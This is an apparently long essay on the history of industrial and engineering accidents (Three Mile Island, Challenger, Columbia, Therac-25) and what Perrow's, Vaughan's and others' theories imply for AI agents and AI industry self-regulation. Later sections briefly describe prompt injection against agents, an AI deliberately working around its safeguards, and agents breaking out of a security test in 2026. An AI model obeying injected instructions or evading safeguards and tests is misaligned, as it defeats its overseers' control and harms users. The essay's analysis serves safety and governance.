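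Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse. Joseph Kelly wrote a memo about it in November 1977. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn warned that if the reactor had been at full power, the core would quite possibly have been uncovered, and he proposed new instructions telling operators when they could safely reduce the injection. Staff in another department worried that following the instructions might fill the pressurizer completely, and referred the question to a manager who did not settle it. Thirteen months after Dunn's warning, operators at Three Mile Island still had not received the instructions. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also investigated Davis-Besse, but had not warned operators at other plants of the same type.

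The information got lost in ordinary office correspondence. Nobody classified it or lied about it, as Soviet officials did after the 1975 accident at Leningrad. This case is more worrying for anyone inclined to trust the engineers, because Dunn did what a good engineer should do.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, studied the accident for the Kemeny commission and built a general theory on it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems are built so that small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody expects, and he thought it was a mistake to look for a single bad part or careless operator. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

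The first of the theory's two conditions is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. At Three Mile Island, steam in the core changed the reading in a tank some distance away. The second is tight coupling, which Perrow defines as "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in Maas, 2018, *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*). In a tightly coupled system, one failure causes the next before anyone can work out what is happening.

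Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two properties as its axes.

| | Simple, visible interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected normal accidents in systems whose parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee and where trouble spreads quickly. A university is very complex, but if two departments get in each other's way, they have months to sort it out. Dams can fail quickly, but engineers understand the ways they fail.

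Organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems also face a dilemma about who should be in charge. Complex interactions mean that the people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for that, so everyone has to follow a plan made in advance. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes Perrow's conclusion that large organisations will remain prone to these accidents because they can't be both centralised and decentralised. The operators who cut the injection of cooling water were following their training, which did not cover the state their reactor was in.

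Perrow was also sceptical about adding safeguards, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs, and adding ten more parts raises that by 21 per cent, to 5,995. Most pairs never matter, but at Three Mile Island two of the important ones involved safety equipment. The relief valve was meant to protect the reactor from excess pressure, and the valves on the emergency feedwater lines were probably closed because of a safety test.

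A safeguard that causes some accidents can still make a plant safer. Suppose a plant is expected to have ten accidents in 10,000 years, and a new device would prevent nine of them but cause five others. The plant would then have six accidents instead of ten, but designers who counted only the accidents prevented would expect just one. Perrow's argument is strongest as an explanation of such gaps between intended and actual safety.

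Perrow's theory fits the control room better than it fits the months before the accident. The operators did not understand what they were seeing, but Dunn had already described the failure in writing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on Perrow, says that designers who had foreseen such a failure would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it. Dunn foresaw it at Babcock & Wilcox, but the company did not even change the instructions.

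### Organisations that seemed to escape

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including the political scientists Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin and the psychologist Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected. They called these high-reliability organisations, and spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a Californian nuclear plant.

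On the carriers, they saw that an organisation could answer Perrow's dilemma by being centralised at some times and decentralised at others. In quiet periods the crew followed rank and the rulebook. When aircraft were landing every minute or so, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes without being punished for it.

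Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two views against the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured the Berkeley group, because the military had money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. In the archives, Sagan found a long series of close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm ring the bell ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

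Sagan also found a safeguard that had created a danger. The air force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it still existed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If the plane had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, commanders would have seen much the same signs as they would in a Soviet attack.

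He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and that secrecy and careerism had kept the military from learning from its close calls. La Porte and his colleagues doubted that the two theories were rivals. They had never promised that good organisation would prevent every accident, and the weapons had not gone off. Perrow gives no rate at which accidents should happen, so neither a decade without one nor a single accident can settle whether he is right. La Porte thought Perrow's theory valuable for a more practical reason. In a passage that *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* quotes, he wrote that it helps to counter the "wistful or short-sighted" views of decision-makers who are only nominally in charge of the systems they direct.

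### Does the theory apply to AI?

Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems might be even more prone to normal accidents than reactors or aircraft. AI systems are opaque, so it can be hard to tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. They also often act faster than a person can intervene. Monitoring software and automatic cut-offs add parts that can fail unnoticed, and they can lead operators to trust a system too much. A stuck valve like the one at Davis-Besse is easy to recognise afterwards, but Maas argued that for some AI systems nobody knows what a near miss would look like, so there may be few warnings to learn from.

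Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They thought a normal accident would eventually happen, because AI was already complex enough and would become tightly coupled as more programs interacted directly.

Developers have since begun connecting many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and pass work to each other. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one has been shown to be safe. For example, two agents can deadlock, each waiting for the other to act first. The paper adds that a single central agent can't manage a very large system, because it would be too slow and everything would depend on it. It recommends a hierarchy that leaves local groups some freedom. Perrow described the same dilemma for human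 staff, and the proposed compromise is similar to what the Berkeley group saw on the carriers.

People who supervise such a group may end up like the operators facing a hundred alarms. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how too much checking encourages people to take mental shortcuts and then rely on the machine when they shouldn't.

Perrow's chart also doesn't account well for similarity between AI agents. Perrow used "coupling" to describe time and slack. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are so close and so similar that bad behaviour spreads quickly among them. Similarity is a separate problem because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. A company that has one copy check another's work is in a similar position to the fuel depot where the operator and the automatic switch both depended on the same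 float.

Most of this is still argument by analogy. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), for instance, uses the way diseases spread in well-connected populations to argue that harmful behaviour could spread faster among tightly coupled agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) acknowledged that there was little data on real failures, partly because companies have reputations to protect. A year before the AI accident of July 2026, it predicted that a serious public failure would happen soon.

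How well AI fits Perrow's theory depends on the system. Few dispute that AI models are opaque, since developers cannot tell from inspecting a trained model how it will answer. But opacity inside one part differs from complex interaction between parts. A chatbot that answers one person's question about a recipe has almost nothing to interact with. The same model, with access to a company's email, payments and code and working alongside a few hundred other agents, would be much closer to the complex end of Perrow's chart.

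Coupling varies even more. Maas noted that an algorithm advising on prison sentences is loosely coupled, because its advice passes through slow-moving courts, whereas one that trades shares or defends a network is not. AI also has an advantage over a reactor because a program does nothing more once its computers stop, although the payments it has made and the messages it has sent remain. At Three Mile Island, the chain reaction stopped within seconds, but the fuel kept producing heat for hours. Developers can also add delays, limit permissions or use different models for different jobs, which is far easier than rebuilding a power station. Maas recommended such measures, but he doubted that companies or armies competing on speed would accept them.

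*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment has to describe the interactions that are supposed to cause the accident. Calling AI in general "complex and tightly coupled" establishes very little. The theory also doesn't cover everything people fear about AI. A misaligned AI that deliberately worked around its safeguards would be a different kind of failure from Three Mile Island, where the valves had no aims, and slack in the system might give both the AI and its operators more time.

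### The industry polices itself

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979 in response to the accident. One of its first tasks was to collect reports of incidents at every plant and share them with the others, which nobody had done with Davis-Besse. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. NRC chair Ho Nieh told him that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

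INPO monitors data from each plant and sends teams to inspect the plants. Joseph Rees, who described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought much of its power came from embarrassment. INPO graded the plants, and once a year the utilities' chief executives met and saw each other's grades. According to Camacho, insurers also refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. An emergency shutdown costs about $10 million even in a simple case, so a plant that avoids them is more profitable.

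The plants did improve. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average reactor produced about 56 per cent of its maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Output is not a direct measure of safety, but operators have fewer emergencies to misread at a plant that rarely breaks down. It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and in the 1990s electricity markets opened to competition and stronger companies bought weak plants. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho cites, modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

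The record includes a serious failure at Davis-Besse. In 2002, when the plant had belonged to INPO for more than twenty years, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

### Could AI companies copy it?

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj proposes that AI companies follow the nuclear industry's example. He argues that the largest developers are "hostages of one another" and should regulate themselves before an accident discredits them and lands them in court. He considers government regulation essential, but thinks the companies need not wait for it.

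Nuclear utilities were "hostages" of each other because one company's accident could close everyone's plants, so each had a reason to make the others more careful. AI companies share some of that fear, as the executives worried about an "AI Chernobyl" show. But they are also hostages in a different sense. Bhardwaj says that if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow, which gives each of them a reason to be less careful.

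The utilities of 1979 mostly did not compete, because each had a monopoly in its own region. A plant manager in Ohio lost no customers by explaining a mistake to one in Pennsylvania. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers worldwide, and Maas warned that they might not share security incidents for fear of revealing how their systems work. They look much more like the new generation of nuclear companies than like the old utilities, so those companies give some idea of what to expect. Of the nine in a federal programme for advanced reactors, many of them startups backed by technology investors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers when Camacho wrote. An adviser to another said it was too early to commit.

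Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every other reactor operator in the country must also contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. One operator's carelessness is therefore a financial risk to the rest. No such law requires AI developers to pay for each other's accidents, though Congress could write one.

INPO has also depended on the regulator. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, and got little response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked on most companies most of the time, but with the worst one it needed the backing of a government agency that could shut down the plant.

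The American government has some of that power over AI, but uses it unpredictably. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, while three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks and Congress was still considering its own. In September the White House announced a voluntary accord with the leading companies. According to Steinbock's *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, external audits and board supervision, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Steinbock objects that nobody can enforce it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. An agency that can block a product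 without publishing its criteria is a poor substitute for the NRC, because an industry body could not tell its members how to avoid being blocked.

Self-regulation can also weaken the regulator it depends on. The NRC now plans to inspect power plants less often, and Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If AI companies built a successful equivalent of INPO, people would probably make the same argument for overseeing them less.

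The exchange of incident reports would be the easiest part to copy, since it requires no grades or power to punish. It would also have been the most useful part in 1978, when only the operators of a few similar reactors needed to hear Dunn's warning. AI developers could start an exchange now if they can recognise their own near misses and are willing to describe them to competitors.

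## Challenger and Columbia: known faults that came to be accepted

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the cold might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Unlike Bert Dunn's warning, which never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, this one reached people who could have acted on it. Thiokol's managers reversed the advice before midnight. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

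President Reagan appointed a commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. In its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the commission found that the seals had failed in a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster, and that engineers had been worried about these joints for more than eight years.

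### A joint that opened the wrong way

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders filled with solid fuel. Where two cylinders met, the rim of one fitted into a groove in the other, and two rubber O-rings around the rocket sealed the gap. Putty kept the hot gas away from the rubber. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the first ring into the gap and seal it. If that ring failed, the second would take over.

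Thiokol's engineers had calculated that the pressure would also close the joint more tightly. When they tested a case with high-pressure water in 1977, the metal parts instead bent away from each other, opening the gap by as much as 1.3 millimetres. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In a later memo he warned that the second ring could lose contact with the metal completely, and the Rogers Commission found no reply.

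Both rings could fail if the joint opened, so they were no more independent than the operator and the switch at the fuel depot. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's own rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver. Many managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases, and Thiokol kept citing it as a reason to accept damage to the first.

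### How the damage became normal

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them to a depth of 1.3 millimetres. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 2.3 millimetres, and showed in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 2.4 millimetres cut away. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985, a ring in the joint near a booster's nozzle lost 4.3 millimetres and never sealed. The second ring held, but the gas had started to erode it too.

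Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights and again for Challenger. He thought a weak leak test had missed a bad ring, and the remedy was to test at higher pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty, and hot gas reached the rings through them. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88.

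In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist and commission member Richard Feynman objected to how officials reasoned from the flights that had returned safely. Officials had noted that erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

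The safe returns were also weak statistical evidence of safety, and the damaged O-rings were more informative about the risk. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. Even at 1 in 25, it had a 38 per cent chance.

In July 1985, Thiokol's seal specialist Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure of the joint could result in "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" Nobody had fixed the joint by December, but when Marshall wanted to clear old problems from its tracking system, Thiokol asked it to close this one. When the commission asked the engineer who drafted the request why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January,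 five days before the launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

### The eve of the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the joints had been at 53°F (12°C), and Boisjoly had found the grease between the rings blackened by escaping gas. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second in flight, and he believed that cold made the rubber too stiff to follow the moving metal. Thiokol's bench tests supported him. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with metal that moved away from it, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

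The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol's plant in Utah with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. According to testimony collected by the Rogers Commission, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Others remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said he might have used some of those words. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

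Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

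Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a rocket was ready. That night the engineers were trying to prove that it would fail, and he said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Feynman told Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, since five of the joints held the next day. Neither side could prove its case, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

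Mulloy had some reason to object, because the 53°F limit was just the temperature of the coldest previous flight, and nobody had shown that the seals became dangerous at that point. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, could see why NASA questioned the limit. But he couldn't see how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature at which he understood the rocket to be qualified. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F.

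None of this reached the officials who made the final decision. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, spoke to Mulloy by phone late that night about the booster recovery ships, but Mulloy did not mention the seals. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known of the 53°F limit. Boisjoly had never disputed management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. He and his colleagues knew enough to recommend a delay but had no power to enforce it.

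### The flights left out of the comparison

During the discussion, the managers compared only the flights with damage. Seven flights had damage in the type of joint that later failed, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Among those flights, there is no particular link between damage and cold. A link appears only when one includes the undamaged flights, as the commission did after the accident.

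| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the twenty warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody knows whether its rings were damaged, which leaves 23 flights to compare. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. The higher pressure NASA adopted for the leak test could also explain the pattern, because all four cold flights came after that change. But among the fifteen flights tested at the highest pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones.

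The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They estimated the chance *p* of damage to each of the six main rings at a temperature of *t* degrees Fahrenheit:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

This gives about 5 per cent at 70°F and 82 per cent at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints. The statisticians combined it with estimates of how often a damaged ring would leak and the second ring would also fail. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure, and so of losing the crew, at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, and at about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F. The 31°F figure is very uncertain because it depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. The 60°F figure is within the range of temperatures at which NASA had already flown.

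This analysis looks easier in hindsight than it was. After the accident, everyone knew to plot temperature, but beforehand the engineers were also considering the putty, the leak test, the size of the rings and the fit of the metal. Anyone who checks a dozen possible causes has a fair chance of finding one striking correlation by coincidence. Temperature had more support than a single correlation, because Thiokol had named it as a factor a year earlier and its bench tests supported this.

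### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and crew. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. About 1 in 25 of all earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and he thought great care might reduce the failure rate to slightly below 1 in 100.

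The engineers disagreed among themselves. Engineers at Marshall put the chance of a shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, closer to the managers' estimate than to that of the Marshall engineers.

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two, or 1 in 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39 per cent, compared with about one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000. Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. They are consistent with anything from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550, and the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is far outside that range.

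### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent about ten years on the records and interviews and rejected many people's conclusion that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls the view she rejected the theory of "amoral calculation".

Vaughan's alternative was the normalization of deviance, the process by which an organisation comes to accept a known departure from its own safety standard. Engineers find something the design does not allow, such as a scorched O-ring. They study it, find a reason to think it tolerable, and record that judgement through the proper procedure. If the shuttle returns safely, they compare the next instance of damage with what they have already accepted rather than with the original standard. The people involved made a series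 of small decisions, each with an argument behind it, so the worsening damage was harder for them to see than it is for someone who reads the whole history at once.

The documents support much of this. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable flying at normal temperatures. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the seals were a critical matter but it was safe to keep flying. McDonald, who argued strongly against the launch, had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the problem. Feynman found the same drift in how NASA judged the main engines. American aviation rules count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing, NASA argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed.

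Schedule pressure still matters in Vaughan's account, but it comes in earlier. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) explains that NASA won approval for the shuttle by convincing Congress that it would fly often enough to pay its own way. The budget assumed a launch rate that NASA never achieved, so NASA would not consider a delay unless data clearly showed a serious threat. This was dangerous even if nobody was reckless, because engineers could hardly ever produce such data for a new and poorly understood fault.

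The commission was harsher about the night before the launch, concluding that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The two explanations are compatible. Years of accepted damage explain why Mulloy found the engineers' case weak, but they don't fully explain why he and Thiokol's managers treated uncertainty as a reason to go ahead when the forecast was more than 20 degrees colder than any previous shuttle launch.

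### Columbia

If reckless managers caused the accident, replacing them should have prevented another, but if Vaughan was right, their successors could also gradually come to accept a known fault in a different part.

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing another crew of seven. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so since the first shuttle flight, and NASA had come to treat the resulting damage as something to repair between missions. Three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece had struck a booster on another flight, and managers had let flights continue while engineers looked for the cause.

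While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get military images of the wing, but managers turned down the request because nobody had shown that the images were needed. Once again the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, and this time they needed the images to do so.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the accident resulted from the programme's history and management and was "not a random event". *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com news report, reports that the board considered NASA's culture as much to blame as the foam. The board also criticised NASA for treating the shuttle as operational when it was still experimental. Vaughan helped write the board's comparison with Challenger, so its agreement with her theory doesn't independently confirm it. But the facts about the foam and the images don't depend on her,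 and they fit her prediction well.

A theory built from two disasters leaves out the many other faults that NASA accepted and that never hurt anyone, because nobody investigated how it came to accept those. Vaughan herself notes that people usually define failures in retrospect, and no organisation can stop work for every anomaly. "Culture" can also become a name for whatever went wrong. Todd La Porte, of the Berkeley group that studied aircraft carriers, calls it a "slippery concept" in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Feynman's test is more useful in practice because people can apply it before an accident. He asked whether anyone understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, and nobody did.

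### Safe runs as evidence about AI agents

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents that read web pages, emails and other outside material. Attackers can hide instructions in this material (prompt injection), and a language model cannot reliably distinguish them from its user's instructions. Rehberger argued that companies know this and still give agents more access with less supervision, because most runs end well and people mistake the absence of an attack for security.

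Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", applied the argument to coding agents in January 2026 and predicted that they would have a disaster like Challenger. He admitted that he too let agents run with few restrictions and felt reassured each time nothing bad happened.

AI developers have far more data than NASA had. Twenty-four safe flights could not rule out a 1 in 10 risk per flight with 95 per cent confidence, whereas 30,000 agent tasks without a serious accident would rule out a risk above about 1 in 10,000 per task. But the calculation assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, and an attacker will search for the conditions in which an agent fails, whereas the cold weather at Challenger's launch came by chance. Many of an agent's mistakes do little harm, and a programmer who can restore lost files from a backup may reasonably tolerate them. That habit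 becomes dangerous when a company gives the same agent control of payments or a hospital's records without reassessing the risk.

Near misses may also be harder to see with AI agents than they were with the shuttle. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight and measured the damage to each O-ring. A company learns that an agent almost obeyed a hidden instruction only if someone checks the logs. The AI accident of July 2026, in which agents broke out of a security test, was not the attack Willison had in mind.

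### Who can stop a release

Warnings by AI experts are also often compared to those before Challenger. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He acknowledges that Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, whereas the link between today's experts and a future superintelligence is much looser, and that leading AI scientists disagree. NASA also had institutions for judging such warnings, even though they failed, and Price thought in 2023 that AI had none. His principle is a good guide to which warnings deserve an investigation, but it does not settle how much evidence should stop a launch, the question that divided the participants in the teleconference.

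In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that they couldn't warn the public freely. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Launching Challenger in the cold broke no law either. Until May 2024, OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

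California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this problem. It bars frontier AI developers from punishing employees who assess or manage critical risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to responsible managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

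These protections would have been valuable at Thiokol in 1985. Ebeling believed that the company should stop shipping rockets, and told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people". Retaliation was also a real danger, as Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified and reinstated him only under pressure from Congress. However, SB 53 would probably not have covered either man in a comparable position, since both worked for a supplier. It would also have made little difference on the night before the launch, because Boisjoly had already told the right people what he thought and a monthly update would have come too late.

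Kroll and his colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that dissenters need standing and real power to affect decisions, as well as protection. They warn that appointing an official critic is not enough, because experiments have found that devil's advocates have little effect when their dissent is not sincere. They think an organisation needs to agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. On the aircraft carriers, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. An AI company could give its safety staff similar authority by deciding, before a model is finished, which test results would block its release.

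A limit set in advance would have helped NASA too. The launch director said he expected the written launch rules to include a temperature limit for the seals, and that he would have obeyed it. But someone also needs the authority to interpret a limit. The rocket already had a limit of 40°F, and Mulloy decided that it applied only to the fuel.

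## Therac-25, 1985–1987: software that replaced physical safeguards

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a cancer-treatment machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses of radiation to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died as a result. The machine's maker, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), didn't understand the faults in its own software, whereas NASA and Thiokol had known about the shuttle's faulty joint for years. AECL repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

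American and Canadian regulators looked into the machine's faults and pressed AECL to fix them, but there was no formal inquiry like those into Three Mile Island and Challenger. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson noted in *Medical Devices*, a later account of the case, that without one, only partial information is available about how AECL developed the software. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson built an approach to safety on cases like this one, and some researchers now apply it to AI.

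### One beam, two treatments

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow, intense beam. In electron mode, used for tumours near the skin, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration before it reached the patient. In X-ray mode, used for deeper tumours, the beam hit a target that gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out their intensity. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron mode.

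The parts for each mode sat on a turntable, which rotated the right ones into the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and an ordinary light, which operators used to line up the patient while the beam was off. The main hazard was a beam of X-ray strength when the turntable was not in the X-ray position, because the target and filter would then be out of the beam's path.

The Therac-20, an earlier two-mode machine built by AECL and the French company CGR, had physical interlocks that stopped it from running in an unsafe state. Separate circuits monitored how the magnets spread the beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded the rest of the machine. The computer was added for convenience, and the machine could work without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all these safeguards, since software could do the checking. According to Leveson and Turner,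 this practice was becoming common as companies decided that hardware backups weren't worth the expense.

One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from an older machine's code. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

The same software now set up the beam and checked that the setup was safe, so one mistake in it could create a danger and hide it. The fuel depot had a similar weakness, because both safeguards relied on the same float, which gave a false reading.

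### The editing fault

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor back up, changed the letter to "e", and pressed Return through the other settings, which were correct. The screen reported that the beam was ready. She had made the correction within about eight seconds, and in that time the program did the following:

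1. It stored the mode and energy as a two-part code. One routine used the first part to set the beam, and another used the second part to position the turntable.
2. The beam routine read the settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. While it waited for the magnets, this routine looked for changes by the operator, but only as long as a certain marker was on. A programming error turned the marker off after the first magnet, so the routine missed any later change.
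4. The turntable routine did register the change, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The program had recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom of the form, took this to mean that the operator had finished, and went ahead. No check compared the beam with the turntable.

The beam came on with X-ray settings and no target or filter in its path. The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. It also showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested, because the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the detectors. She pressed the key to proceed, as she had often done after harmless pauses. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him, because her video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

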